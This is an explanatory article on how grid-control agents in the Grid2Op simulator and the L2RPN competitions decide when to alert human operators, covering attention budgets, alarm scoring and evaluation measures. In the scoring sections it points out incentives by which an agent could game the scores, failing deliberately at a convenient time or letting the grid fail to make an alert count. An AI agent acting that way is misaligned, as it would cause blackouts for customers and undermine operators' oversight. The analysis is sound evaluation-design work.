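# When an autonomous grid-control agent should alert its human operator under a limited attention budget

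## Why a grid-control agent needs to call its operator

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to towns and factories. Operators in control rooms watch the flow on every line day and night, and intervene when a line is about to carry more than it safely can. Since 2019, researchers have been building agents, which are programs that do part of this work on simulated grids. At each time step, an agent observes the grid and chooses a control action. Good agents keep a simulated grid running through most test weeks, but not all of them. An operator could help in the weeks when the agent fails, but only with some notice, so the agent needs to be able to send an alert, meaning any message that asks for the operator's attention.

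### From overload to blackout

Current heats a wire, and the heat grows with the square of the current, so a tenth more current means about a fifth more heat. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) explains that the heated metal expands and the line sags until current can jump to the ground or a tree, and names this as the cause of the 2003 blackout in North America. Every line therefore has a thermal limit. The usual measure of strain is line loading (ρ), which is the current on the line divided by its thermal limit. A line is overloaded when ρ is above 1.

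Operators normally have a few minutes to deal with an overload before automatic protection disconnects the line. The 2021 competition, the source of much of the evidence on alerts, allowed about 15 minutes, or three of the simulation's five-minute steps, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). The default settings in Grid2Op, the simulator behind the competitions, work the same way. A line may spend two steps above its limit, and protection trips it if the overload lasts any longer (Grid2Op, *Parameters*). The line trips at once if it exceeds a hard threshold, which is a set multiple of the thermal limit.

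Tripping protects the line, but customers still want the same power, so its flow shifts to other lines. The extra flow may overload a second line and then a third, which is called a cascade. Grid2Op simulates a cascade by computing the flows, disconnecting every line that has broken the overload rules, and repeating until no more lines trip. All of this happens within a single time step, so if the overloads are heavy enough to pass the hard threshold, a cascade can start and finish between two of the agent's observations, before it can act. The scenario ends in failure as soon as some demand goes unsupplied.

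### What the agent can do, and what it can foresee

The cheapest remedy is to change how the grid is connected. The agent can switch a line in or out, or split a substation. A substation in these simulations has two busbars, the metal bars that connect lines, generators and loads. Moving some of these connections to the second bar turns one junction into two and redistributes power over the surrounding lines. The more expensive remedies change production. Redispatch raises the output of some generators and lowers that of others, and curtailment holds wind or solar output below what the weather would allow. Real operators can also cut off customers as a last resort, but in the competition that counts as failure.

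Marot and colleagues count more than 70,000 discrete actions in the 2021 environment, but the agent may reconfigure only one substation per step and must then leave that substation alone for about 15 minutes. A remedy that requires four moves therefore takes at least four steps, which is longer than an overloaded line can stay in service.

The agent has nearly full information about the present state of the grid, including every flow, load, generator output and disconnected line. It can also simulate an action before taking it. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* gives the example of an agent that tests each candidate action over the next three steps and takes the best. Forecasts help with these simulations, and Artelys' *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), by a team that took part in that competition, lists the expected state of the grid over the next hour among the agent's inputs. But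 demand and renewable output can differ from the forecast, and no forecast includes the sudden loss of a line.

Grid companies generally prepare for sudden losses by following the N-1 rule, which says the grid should stay within its limits after the loss of any single element. An N-1 simulation checks this by removing each line in turn from the model and recomputing the flows, and Grid2Op lets an agent run the check itself. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* distinguishes a grid that stays within limits after a loss without intervention from one that quick corrective action would bring back within limits. It adds that a grid can pass at every step and still fail over a longer period. For instance, a battery might cover for a lost line for five minutes but run empty before the line returns.

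### The simulator, the competitions and the attacks

Grid2Op is an open-source Python package from the French transmission operator RTE. It runs a power-flow solver in a loop of observation and action, so an agent can learn by trial and error without acting on a real grid. A typical scenario covers a week in 2,016 five-minute steps, with its own pattern of demand, production and planned maintenance. The project moved to LF Energy, the Linux Foundation's energy branch, in May 2025 (Donnot, 2025, *Powering Up Open Innovation*). In June 2026, LF Energy also took in AINETUS, a set of AI tools for grid control rooms that came out of the European research project AI4REALNET and connects to Grid2Op (LF Energy, 2026).

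RTE leads the competition series, "Learning to run a power network" or L2RPN. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), the design paper for a later edition, lists grids of 20 lines in 2019 and 59 in 2020. More than 300 people entered the main 2020 competition, and a team from Baidu with no background in power systems won both of its tracks. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of the 24 test weeks on the track with surprise line losses still went unfinished, most of them in winter, when demand is high. The 2021 edition kept the 36-substation grid from that track and added the regional alarm, an alert that names one of three areas of the grid. The 2022 and 2023 editions used a grid with far more wind and solar power, according to the survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement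 Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). The 2023 edition also added the line alert, which warns that the agent may not cope if a particular line is lost.

The surprise losses come from an "opponent", a second program that disconnects lines. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) introduced it so that agents would learn during training to withstand N-1 losses, without having to simulate each one during operation. In 2020 an attack came once a day and lasted four hours, which was too easy to anticipate. For 2021 the designers randomised the times, still averaging about one attack a day, and let each attack last between two and eight hours. The opponent disconnects one line at a time from a list of ten and favours heavily loaded ones. All competitors face attacks at the same times and for the same durations, but not always on the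 same lines. Restricting the attacks to ten known lines makes the problem easier than on a real grid, where anything can break, and lets an agent check every possible attack with ten simulations per step.

### One line loss, two bad ways to handle it

In this research, human operators remain responsible for the grid. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier et al., 2020) argues that running a critical system takes coordination, responsibility and accountability, which only people can reasonably provide today. It also describes operators who already supervise everything on dozens of screens and cannot take on much more. An agent that needs constant watching would add to that load, so it has to let operators attend to other work and alert them when they are needed.

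Grid2Op's tutorial *Power Grid 101* illustrates the difficulty with a grid of five substations and eight lines, several of them already near their limits. Lightning takes out the line between substations 0 and 3. The loading on three other lines jumps by 12 to 18 percentage points, and the line from substation 0 to substation 2 reaches its thermal limit. Splitting substation 2 is a cheap way to relieve that line, and it overloads nothing else.

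Suppose demand then rises and pushes the strained line over its limit, and the agent never sends alerts. If the agent finds the split, the operator didn't need to know. If it does not, it may spend two or three steps on moves that fail to help. Then the line trips, its power shifts to lines with little spare capacity, and the operator learns of the trouble from the blackout, or a few minutes before it. By then the agent may have rearranged a substation or two, so the grid has changed since the operator last studied it. Engineers call this being out of the loop. In their paper on the trust competition, Marot and colleagues describe operators who have stopped monitoring and, when forced to step in, do not know what the problem is or where it lies. They attribute this to "too much reliability", because the better the agent usually does, the less reason anyone has to keep watching. The 2020 paper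 on assistants adds the danger that operators who rely on automation for years lose the skill to take over at all.

On the same grid, an agent that alerts at every overload would message the operator as soon as the line passed its limit. The operator would drop other work and start a study, only for the agent to clear the overload five minutes later by splitting substation 2. The alert would be accurate but would waste the operator's time. Attacks come roughly every day and peaks in demand cause more overloads, so these interruptions would be frequent. By the time a loss occurs that the agent cannot handle, the operator may have stopped taking its alerts seriously. In the 2021 competition's terms, the attention budget, a number representing the operator's available attention, may be too low for another alarm.

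Even the useful alerts from this second agent tend to come late. Once an overload starts the countdown, at most 15 minutes remain before the first line trips, which is less time than the competition's designers thought an operator ideally needs to study the situation properly. An earlier alert must rely on a prediction made while every line is still within its limit.

### The right alert depends on the agent

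The line loss and the loading were identical in both versions of the story, so whether an alert was worth sending depended on whether the agent would find the split. N-1 simulation can show that losing a certain line would overload another, and a longer search can show that a remedy exists. But neither shows whether this particular agent would choose that remedy in time, which is what the operator cares about.

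Marot and colleagues wrote a simple alarm rule and tested it with two agents. If a line is out of service and any other line is overloaded, the rule sends a regional alarm for the area of the overload. One agent never acted, while the other simulated many possible remedies and applied the best. Both agents ran the same 24 scenarios and failed in every one. The rule produced a successful alarm in 14 of the idle agent's failures and 10 of the active agent's.

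Their explanation is that an overload with a line missing means nearly certain collapse if nobody responds, so for the idle agent the rule comes close to detecting failure directly. The active agent cleared many of those overloads itself, but each one still triggered an alarm and used up attention budget, sometimes leaving too little for the real failure. The remaining failures were also harder to predict, since some struck suddenly after an attack. The gap of four in 24 could easily be chance, and the comparison is loose because the two agents failed at different moments for different reasons. But a refined version of the rule widened the gap, and the mechanism is hard to dispute. It implies that as agents improve, the easy failures disappear first and the state of the grid gives less warning of the rest, just when the operator has the most reason to have stopped watching.

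### Why the designers spoke of trust

The 2021 competition's designers tied alerts to trust, rather than treating them only as a forecasting exercise, because they saw lack of trust as the barrier to using agents in control rooms at all. They reasoned that an imperfect agent might still be used there if the operator could rely on it to flag situations it might handle badly. They borrowed a model from Charles Green's "Trust Equation", in which trust rests on reliability, credibility and intimacy.

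Reliability means that the agent acts consistently in similar situations and recognises the limits of its competence. Credibility comes from transparency, which means explaining what is wrong and where. Intimacy is the quality of the relationship between agent and operator over time, which grows when the agent interrupts for good reason and suffers when it raises false alarms or fails without warning. Marot (2022), in the slides *AI assistant congestion management*, shows how each became something a computer could score. Reliability became operating performance and the ability to raise alerts, credibility became the time and place named in the alert, and intimacy became the attention budget.

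The competition simplifies the control room considerably. An alert that names one of three areas explains little, and the operator is represented by a number that rises and falls by fixed rules. The simulated agent also carries out its own actions, whereas Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, describe a control room in which the agent recommends an action, with its predicted effect and a level of confidence, and a human dispatcher accepts it or looks for another. These simplifications gave the designers a version of the problem that anyone could run thousands of times. In it, an agent loses points if it gives no warning before a failure, including when it has already used up too much of the operator's attention to give one when it is needed.

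## How the operator's attention is modelled as a budget

The attention budget in the 2021 competition falls whenever the agent sends a regional alarm and recovers slowly the rest of the time. No simulated operator answers the alarm, so the grid behaves as it would have without the alarm. By sending an alarm, the agent gives up the chance to send another one soon.

### The 2021 rule

Marot and colleagues write the budget at time step t as αₜ. With their cap included, it changes at every step as follows:

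- αₜ₊₁ = αₜ − κ, if the agent sends an alarm at step t
- αₜ₊₁ = the smaller of αₜ + μ and A, if it does not

Each alarm reduces the attention budget αₜ by κ = 1. Each five-minute step without an alarm restores μ, up to a cap of A = 3. The designers set the recovery rate at 1.5 per day, and a day has 288 steps, so μ is 1.5/288, or 1/192. The agent can send an alarm only when αₜ is at least κ.

The budget's behaviour depends only on two ratios. A/κ, here three, is the number of alarms the agent can send in a row from a full budget. κ/μ, here 192, is the number of steps without an alarm needed to restore the budget used by one alarm, which takes 16 hours. Computer networks use nearly the same rule, called a token bucket, to let a connection send short bursts of data while limiting its average rate. Marot and colleagues present their values of A, κ and μ as settings for the competition and do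 not derive them from measurements of operators.

The designers also wanted a rule that would fit a Markov decision process, the mathematical framework in which many of these agents learn. The chances of each next state in such a process depend only on the current state and the action, so an agent can decide without a record of the past. A rule like "no more than ten alarms in the last seven days" would fit only if the state included a list of recent alarms, which the budget replaces with one number.

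The current budget has to be part of the state because the condition of the grid alone does not determine what the agent can do. For the same grid flows, an agent with a budget of 2.6 can warn the operator now and send another alarm straight afterwards, while an agent with a budget of 0.4 cannot send any for almost ten hours. An agent trained without the budget among its inputs could not tell these situations apart.

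### Three alarms, then sixteen hours of silence

Suppose the budget is full at 08:00 on Monday. A line goes down, others overload, and the agent sends an alarm at each of the next three steps.

| Time | Agent | Budget before | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | sends an alarm | 3 | 2 |
| Monday 08:05 | sends an alarm | 2 | 1 |
| Monday 08:10 | sends an alarm | 1 | 0 |
| Monday 08:15 to Tuesday 00:10 | stays quiet for 192 steps | 0 | 1 |
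| Tuesday 00:15 | can send an alarm again | 1 | 0 if it does |

After the budget runs out at 08:15 on Monday, the agent cannot alert the operator until 00:15 on Tuesday. With about one attack a day, the chance of a new one in those 16 hours is a little under 50%. If the agent sends no alerts on Tuesday either, the budget is full again at 08:15 on Wednesday, 48 hours after it ran out.

An agent that uses its budget as fast as the budget recovers can send one alarm every 193 steps, or 1.49 a day, since the budget doesn't recover during the step with the alarm. This is more than enough for one alarm per attack. The budget becomes a constraint when attacks cluster or when the agent sends several alarms about the same attack.

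The maximum number of alarms in a week also depends on the starting budget, which Marot and colleagues do not give. A script for a smaller grid of 14 substations, RTE's *generate_sample.py* (2021), uses the same cost, cap and recovery rate and starts the budget at 2. If B is the starting budget and n is the number of alarms in a week of 2,016 steps, the budget recovers by 1/192 on at most 2,016 − n steps, so n is at most B + (2,016 − n)/192. The limit is 12 alarms if the budget starts at 2 and 13 if it starts at 3.

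Few sensible agents would get near that total, because the budget cannot recover above 3. The agent has no more budget after a quiet week than after two quiet days. Even with a full budget, it can send at most three alarms in any hour and four in any 24 hours.

The timing of alarms therefore matters as much as their total number. For example, two agents might each start with a full budget and send six alarms in a week. The first sends one every 28 hours. Its budget drops to 2 after each alarm and is full again before the next, so it can always warn the operator. The second sends two bursts of three, a few days apart. It cannot send anything for 16 hours after each burst, a total of 32 hours, or 19% of the week. Three bursts of two would have avoided this, because two alarms from a full budget leave enough for a third.

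The two best agents entered in 2021 sent 0.63 and 0.78 alarms a day, but the first was blocked by a budget below 1 for 1.5% of the time and the second for 10%. A simple queueing calculation suggests that sending alarms at random moments would have blocked them about 1.6% and 3% of the time. So most of the second agent's blocked time came from sending alarms close together rather than from sending more of them.

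### How the agent keeps track

According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Observation.baseObservation*, each observation includes the current budget, so the agent does not have to calculate it. The observation also includes the number of steps since the last successful alarm, both overall and for each area of the grid, and a flag that is true if the agent tried to send an alarm at the previous step but the budget was too low. The step counts are useful because an alarm's value depends on how long before a failure it came, which the agent cannot work out from the budget alone.

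In RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Environment.baseEnv*, the simulator begins each step by checking whether the agent's grid action is legal. It then registers the action with the attention budget, and only afterwards applies any attack and computes the new flows. If the budget is too low for an alarm, the simulator refuses it, returns a reason, and continues the scenario. The refusal does not cancel the grid action, so the agent can still switch a line or split a substation when it cannot alert the operator.

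When a grid action breaks the rules, the simulator replaces the whole action with "do nothing" before it registers anything with the budget, so any regional alarm in the same action is lost. In the 2021 environment, an agent that is in trouble and needs to warn the operator must therefore make sure its grid action is legal. The later code for line alerts explicitly keeps the alert in this situation.

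The published equation does not cover failed attempts to raise an alarm. If the budget did not recover during a step with a refused alarm, an agent that tried again at every step would never have enough budget to raise one. The agent can avoid this by checking the budget before each attempt.

The simulator creates an attention budget only for regional alarms and resets it at the start of every scenario. It switches the budget off in environments with line alerts, and a comment in the code lists an alert budget as still to be implemented.

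### The rule and the idea behind it

The budget represents intimacy, which should grow with relevant warnings, shrink with needless ones and drop sharply after a failure the agent did not warn about. Marot and colleagues also expect the operator to have more attention available for a more accurate and transparent agent.

Under the implemented rule, every alarm reduces the attention budget by 1 and every step without an alarm adds 1/192, whether or not the alarms are relevant. If one agent sends three alarms, each just before a crisis that it barely survives, and another sends three at the same times for no good reason, their budgets are identical. A more accurate agent may well keep a higher budget, but only because it sends fewer alarms. Relevance instead affects the score after a failure.

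Doing better within a single scenario is difficult in practice because the competition counts an alarm as relevant only if a failure follows it, and a failure ends the scenario. By the time it is clear that an alarm was relevant, the agent has no steps left in which to use a larger budget. A penalty for an unwarned failure also comes too late to affect the agent's remaining steps. The larger budget and the penalty would matter only if the budget carried over from one week to the next, as a working relationship does, but the simulator resets it each week, even for an agent that has repeatedly wasted the operator's time.

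The budget is better understood as a limit on interruptions than as a model of trust, and even as a limit it leaves out a good deal. It recovers in the same way at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m., although a control room's staff and work may differ between those hours. Only the agent's own alarms reduce it, so it does not account for storms, maintenance jobs or calls from neighbouring grid companies. An alarm about a familiar overload reduces the budget as much as one that requires a long study. The designers thought an operator should ideally have 35 minutes' notice to study a problem, yet the rule allows three alarms within ten minutes, when the operator would still be working on the first.

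Some of this would be easy to add. The observation already contains the hour and day of the week, so μ could vary over the day without breaking the Markov framework, and κ could be larger for a harder problem. Choosing the values would be difficult because they would have to come from real operators.

Long periods without alarms are harder to model, because one number cannot easily represent both how free operators are to respond and how well they understand the situation. In the equation, every step without an alarm restores attention, up to the budget's maximum. After six days without an alarm the budget is full, but a real operator might understand the grid's current state poorly.

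### Other ways to limit alerts

The simplest alternative is a minimum gap between alerts. The two best agents in 2021 used one in addition to the budget, with a gap of three steps for the winner and five for the runner-up. A short gap helps stop an agent repeating alerts about the same overload, but it does little to limit the total. A gap of three steps would allow 672 alarms a week. A gap alone would have to be 16 hours long to bring the average down to the budget's 1.5 a day, and then the agent could not send a second warning if the situation changed an hour after the first. The budget's main advantage is that it allows a short burst while still limiting the average.

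A cap on simultaneous alerts suits line alerts better, because an agent can have alerts active on several lines at once. An example agent from RTE (2023) simulates the loss of each line that the opponent might attack and raises alerts for the worst cases, with a default alert percentage of 30. If that percentage applies to the attackable lines, a grid with ten of them would have at most three alerts at a time. The cap makes the agent rank the dangers, which helps an operator who can prepare for only a few. But it does not limit how long alerts last. An agent could keep three active all week, and the operator would probably stop looking at them within days. Because the simulator counts one line for one step as one alert, the week's total would be 6,048.

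Another approach is to penalize each needless alert. The 2021 alarm reward does not do this. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward* gives the maximum reward to an agent that reaches the end of the scenario, however many alarms it sent. After a failure caused by line trips, it scores each alarm that the budget allowed and returns the highest score, so the other alarms reduce the budget but not the reward. The 2023 design comes closer because it treats an alert as incorrect if the opponent attacks the line and the agent survives. However, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* describes a reward that is zero except after an attack or at a blackout, so an alert on a line that nobody attacks carries no penalty, even if the operator spent an hour preparing for it.

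If each alert carries a penalty, an agent can weigh it against the risk of staying silent and is never prevented from reporting something urgent. However, nothing limits the total. In a bad week, forty alerts might each be worth the penalty, although no operator could deal with all of them. Someone must also decide which alerts were needless, which is much easier in a simulator than in a control room. If a warning leads a real operator to prevent a failure, the record shows an alert followed by no failure, just as it would after a false alarm. Penalising both kinds of alert would teach the agent to hold back its most useful warnings. Marot and colleagues' original idea, that intimacy should depend on relevance, would run into the same problem.

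The agent could instead estimate the operator's workload from behaviour, such as how quickly they acknowledge alerts, how many tasks they have open, or how often they switch screens. This would capture much of what the fixed budget leaves out, including the time of day, other work and the difficulty of earlier alerts. Planning would be harder, however, because attention would become a hidden part of the state that the agent has to infer rather than observe. The signals are also ambiguous. An operator who takes ten minutes to acknowledge an alert may be overloaded, in which case the agent should send fewer alerts, or may have stopped paying attention, in which case another alert might help. Telling these cases apart would require data from operators at work, whereas a fixed budget can be simulated for thousands of weeks without any.

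## How alerts are scored for timing, location and number

The attention budget limits how many regional alarms an agent can send, and an alarm reduces the budget by the same amount whether or not it is useful. In the 2021 competition, usefulness affected a separate alarm score, which depended on how the scenario ended. The 2023 competition replaced this score with one based on what happened after each attack.

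### The 2021 alarm score

Marot and colleagues define the alarm score S for one week-long scenario as follows:

- S = 100, if the agent reaches the end of the week
- S = 100 × (1 − |L − 35| / 25) × F, if the grid fails and the agent sent a relevant alarm L minutes earlier
- S = −200, if the grid fails and the agent sent no relevant alarm

An alarm is relevant if L, the notice it gives before a failure, is between 10 and 60 minutes, and the score peaks at 35 minutes. The designers ruled out the last 10 minutes as too late for the operator to study the problem, and anything over an hour as not selective enough. The factor F is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it does not. If an agent sends several relevant alarms before a failure, only the highest-scoring one counts.

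The agent's total for the week is 0.3 times its alarm score plus 0.7 times an operating score based on the cost of running the grid. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.icaps_2021_scores* uses the same weights.

The designers gave survival the maximum score of 100 because they wanted agents to avoid failure above all. However, a failure also scores 100 if the agent warned of it exactly 35 minutes ahead and named the right area, so only the operating score distinguishes the two outcomes.

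### A worked case

In one of the December test weeks, the runner-up's grid failed at step 709. Its best alarm came eight steps (40 minutes) earlier and named the wrong area. The alarm was 5 minutes from the ideal time, so the formula gives 100 × (1 − 5/25) × 0.67, or about 54, but Marot and colleagues list a score of 64.

The gap comes from the shape of the timing curve. RTE's code for the alarm reward uses a quadratic curve, 1 − (d/w)², where d is the distance from the ideal time and w is half the width of the window. With d at one step and w at five, the timing factor is 0.96, and two thirds of that is 0.64, which matches the published score of 64. The other eight positive scores listed for the two best agents also fit this curve, so the competition evidently used it.

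| Steps before failure | Linear, right area | Linear, wrong area | Quadratic, right area | Quadratic, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| 6 or 8 | 80 | 54 | 96 | 64 |
| 5 or 9 | 60 | 40 | 84 | 56 |
| 4 or 10 | 40 | 27 | 64 | 43 |
| 3 or 11 | 20 | 13 | 36 | 24 |
| 2 or 12 | 0 | 0 | −200 | −200 |

The quadratic curve is nearly flat around its peak. An alarm 10 minutes from the ideal time loses 16 points, compared with 40 on the linear curve, while naming the wrong area always reduces the score by a third. So an alarm for the right area 20 minutes before a failure earns the same 64 points as an alarm for the wrong area 40 minutes before it, although the second gives the operator twice the notice.

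An alarm exactly 10 or 60 minutes before a failure, at the edges of the window, has a timing factor of zero, and the code treats it as no alarm. The agent then gets −200, where the published formula would give 0. In practice, an alarm has to come between 15 and 55 minutes before the failure to count.

A single five-minute step can therefore change an agent's score by more than 200 points. In one February week, the two best agents both sent their best alarm at step 20. The winner's grid failed at step 22, for a score of −200, and the runner-up's failed at step 23, for a score of 24.

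### How the code decides which area was right

When overloaded lines trip, the simulator records the order. RTE's environment code marks the lines that start a cascade with 0, the lines that trip just after them with 1, and so on. The alarm reward looks up the areas that the lines marked 0 belong to. The alarm is right if it names any of those areas.

An alarm that names several areas always gets the same reduced factor as an alarm for the wrong area. Without this rule, an agent could always name all three areas and be right. But the rule also makes guessing a single area score higher on average than naming several. If the cascade starts in one area, a random guess is right a third of the time, so its average factor is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.78, compared with 0.67 for naming two or three. This makes sense in a competition, but a control-room operator would probably prefer to know that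 the agent was unsure.

The simulator clears its record of tripped lines at the start of each step, so the library's alarm reward counts only the lines that trip in the final step. For example, an overloaded line might trip in the north ten minutes before the final cascade starts in the south. An alarm for the north would then count as wrong, even though relieving that line might have prevented the blackout.

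Some failures involve no line trip in the final step. For example, an agent may have used so much redispatch that the generators can no longer follow demand. In these cases, the library's reward gives the minimum score, even if the agent sent a perfectly timed alarm.

This reward, which developers can use to train agents, also has different default values from the competition's score. It halves the score for a wrong area instead of reducing it by a third. Its penalty for an unwarned failure is −1 on a scale where survival earns 1. That is equivalent to −100 on the competition's scale, where the penalty was −200. Training on the defaults therefore puts more weight on location and less on unwarned failures than the competition did.

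### What a false alarm cost in 2021

A false alarm reduced the attention budget but not the score, so an agent could survive all 24 test weeks, interrupt its operator with 240 false alarms and still get a perfect alarm score.

The risk of running out of budget before a real failure discourages needless alarms. An alarm earns points only if the grid fails 3 to 11 steps later, so each one covers nine possible failure times. An agent that ignored the grid and sent an alarm every 193 steps, the fastest rate the budget can sustain, would cover about 5% of all possible failure times, so an agent has to recognise danger to do much better.

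Once it does, it can use the budget to raise alarms as a precaution. Three alarms spaced nine steps apart cover 27 consecutive failure times, or two and a quarter hours. On a dangerous evening this would protect the score well, but the operator would get three alarms in 90 minutes about a failure that might never happen. Near the end of a week, even the budget stops discouraging false alarms, because leftover budget has no value.

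The rule also creates an incentive to fail at a convenient time. Suppose an agent named the right area 35 minutes ago and has no budget left. It cannot save the grid but could keep it running for another hour. Its alarm score would be 100 if it failed now and −200 if it failed an hour later. Because the alarm score has a weight of 0.3, the difference is 90 points in the week's total, far more than an extra hour of operation could add. Marot and colleagues saw no sign of agents failing deliberately in the weeks they examined.

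### The 2023 line alert

A line alert means the agent expects the grid to fail within an hour if it loses that line now, so the agent doesn't have to predict when an attack will come. This removes a serious problem with the regional alarm. Many unwarned failures in 2021 came so soon after an attack that any alarm sent in response was too late to count.

The simulator judges the alert when the opponent attacks the line. RTE's code for the alert reward has these default values:

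| | Agent survives the next 12 steps | Grid fails within 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No alert on the attacked line | +1 | −10 |
| Alert on the attacked line | −1 | +2 |

Failing without an alert is by far the worst outcome, so the defaults favour sending an alert even when failure is fairly unlikely.

The alert has to be active at the step when the attack begins. The simulator applies attacks after the agent submits its action, so the agent cannot wait to see an attack before raising an alert. An earlier alert does not count if the agent has dropped it. An agent that expects to fail if it loses a certain line therefore has to renew the alert at every step while the danger lasts.

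The reward arrives 12 steps after the attack begins if the agent survives, or immediately if the grid fails. The agent also gets +1 for completing the scenario. The reward is zero at all other steps, so a learning algorithm gets little feedback, and most of it arrives an hour after the decision that led to it.

When several lines are attacked, the code averages their scores. Suppose the opponent attacks two lines at once and the agent had an alert on only one. The agent gets 0 if it survives (the average of +1 and −1) and −4 if the grid fails (the average of +2 and −10). After a failure, the average includes every line attacked in the past hour, even if only one of those attacks caused the failure.

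The competition's total score combined the operating score, the assistant score, which covers alerts, and a score for the use of renewable energy. The score class from RTE (2023) weights these at 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, respectively. The final scores in Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) are consistent with these weights. A dedicated class computes the assistant score and may not use the default rewards in the table.

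The score class multiplies the assistant score by 100 and sets a floor of −300 for each scenario. If the best possible score is 100, as this scaling suggests, alerts could change a week's total by up to 400 × 0.25, or 100 points, in 2023, compared with 300 × 0.3, or 90 points, in 2021. Alerts could therefore affect a week's total slightly more in 2023, despite their lower weight.

### What the 2023 score leaves out

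Line alerts have no budget, and the default reward ignores alerts on lines the opponent doesn't attack. On a grid with ten lines that the opponent might attack, an agent decides at each step whether to have an alert on each line. That makes 20,160 decisions a week, of which seven single-line attacks would test seven.

Extra alerts can still lower the score, because the agent does not know which line the opponent will attack. Suppose attacks come once a day on average and fall evenly on the ten lines. An agent that keeps a needless alert on one line all week can expect 0.7 attacks on that line. Each attack lowers its score by 2 points, the difference between +1 and −1, so the expected loss is 1.4 points. By comparison, leaving out an alert before a failure lowers the score by 12 points.

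The penalty for a needless alert depends on how often the opponent attacks the line, but doesn't account for how much work the alert creates. A needless alert on a rarely attacked line adds almost no penalty, even if the operator needs hours to prepare for losing that line. Three needless alerts are penalized three times as much as one, but the penalty per alert does not rise as the operator becomes overloaded.

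The default reward also doesn't cover failures without a recent attack. If demand rises during planned maintenance and causes a blackout, the agent gets zero whether or not it had any alerts active. A regional alarm could have warned of that failure, but a line alert can't represent it.

The 12-step limit also excludes slower failures. In 2021, some failures came in the last part of an attack. Under the 2023 rule, an agent that survives for an hour after losing a line and fails in the second hour gets +1 if it sent no alert and −1 if it did, and the failure earns zero. Conversely, if an unrelated overload causes a blackout 50 minutes after an attack, the code still treats the alert on the attacked line as correct.

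The score also doesn't reward early notice. An alert sent in the same step as the attack earns as much as one that has been active for three hours. If the cascade also happens in that step, the operator gets no usable warning, but the agent still scores +2.

The defaults can even reward failure. Suppose an agent has an alert on a line, the opponent attacks it, and no further attacks follow that week. If the agent survives, it gets −1 for the false alert and +1 for completing the scenario, a total of 0. If it fails within the hour, it gets +2. A developer who trained an agent on this reward alone might therefore teach it to let the grid fail to make its alert correct. In the competition, the operating score discourages this by penalising blackouts.

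### Comparing agents across weeks

The tests differed between agents even though the attacks came at the same times. The opponent favours heavily loaded lines, and an agent's earlier actions affect the loading, so two agents can lose different lines at the same moment. This matters especially for line alerts, because the attacked line determines which alert the simulator tests. An agent that fails partway through the week also misses the remaining attacks, so the number of tests varies between agents too.

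The average score over 24 weeks depends heavily on a few penalties. In 2021, a failure without warning scored 300 points less than survival, so each one lowered the average by 12.5 points. Giving 40 minutes' notice instead of 15 in an alarm that named the wrong area raised the average by less than 2 points.

Chance can easily produce differences of this size. If an agent fails in eight of the test weeks, has an even chance of warning of each failure, and scores 64 when it succeeds, its average alarm score would vary between sets of test weeks with a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two equally good agents could easily score 20 points apart.

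Survival also has such a large effect on the alarm score that an agent that never warns its operator can score almost as well as one that warns of every failure. If agent A sends no alarms and survives 23 of 24 weeks, it scores 100 in each of those 23 weeks and −200 in the other, for an average of 87.5. Agent B fails in eight of the 24 weeks but warns of every failure with a score of 64, for an average of 88.

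Artelys describes the same connection in the 2023 competition, where a perfect agent should raise no alerts and a poor one should raise many. This is reasonable, since an operator would rather have an agent that can handle everything. But the score does not measure how well the agent would recognise its limits on a harder grid.

The operating score treats survival differently. A reply to djmax008 (2020) in *0 Score Issue*, a forum thread from an earlier competition, explains that an agent gets 100 for completing a scenario with much lower losses, 0 for matching an agent that does nothing, and −100 for failing completely. The person asking had completed a week and scored 0, because doing nothing would also have worked. The 2021 score builds on the 2020 scoring code. If it kept this scale, an idle agent in an easy week would get 0 for operation and 100 for alarms without raising any. Its weighted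 total would be 30 points, all from the alarm score.

### Measures that separate survival from alerting

Five measures, reported alongside the number of weeks survived, would give a clearer picture:

- Alerts per day is the number of separate alerts divided by the days the agent actually ran the grid.
- The share of alerts followed by failure is the number of alerts with a failure in the chosen time window, divided by all alerts.
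- The share of failures warned of is the number of failures with at least one alert in that window, divided by all failures.
- Lead time is the time from the first alert about a problem to the failure.
- Area accuracy is the share of warned failures for which the alert named the area where the cascade began.

The table applies them to agents A and B, and to an agent C that has the same failures and successful alarms as B but sends more false alarms. It assumes that B and C each ran the grid for 140 days in total, and that B sent 40 alarms and C sent 140.

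| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks survived | 23 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| 2021 alarm score | 87.5 | 88 | 88 |
| Alarms per day | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Alarms followed by failure | no alarms | 20% | 6% |
| Failures warned of | 0 of 1 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Lead time | no alarms | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Area accuracy | no alarms | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The alarm scores are almost identical, but the agents would be very different to work with. Agent A almost never fails, but gives no warning when it does. Agent B warns of every failure but raises four false alarms for each correct one. Agent C raises more than 16 false alarms for each correct one. B and C also always name the wrong area, so an operator would soon learn to ignore that part of the alarm.

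The line-alert total in Grid2Op's *Observation* rises at every step that an alert stays active, so to estimate interruptions, an evaluator should count an unbroken alert on one line as a single alert and separately report how many are active at a time. The observation also records how long each alert has been active and how long ago each line was attacked. From these, an evaluator can work out how long before the attack the alert began and how long after the attack the failure occurred.

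The share of line alerts followed by failure should be calculated only from alerts on lines the opponent attacked, because the other alerts remain untested. An evaluator could test the others too by copying the simulation, removing the line named in the alert and letting the agent run for another hour. This would take much more computing time, but it would show whether an agent that keeps 30 alerts active is cautious or cannot tell which lines matter.

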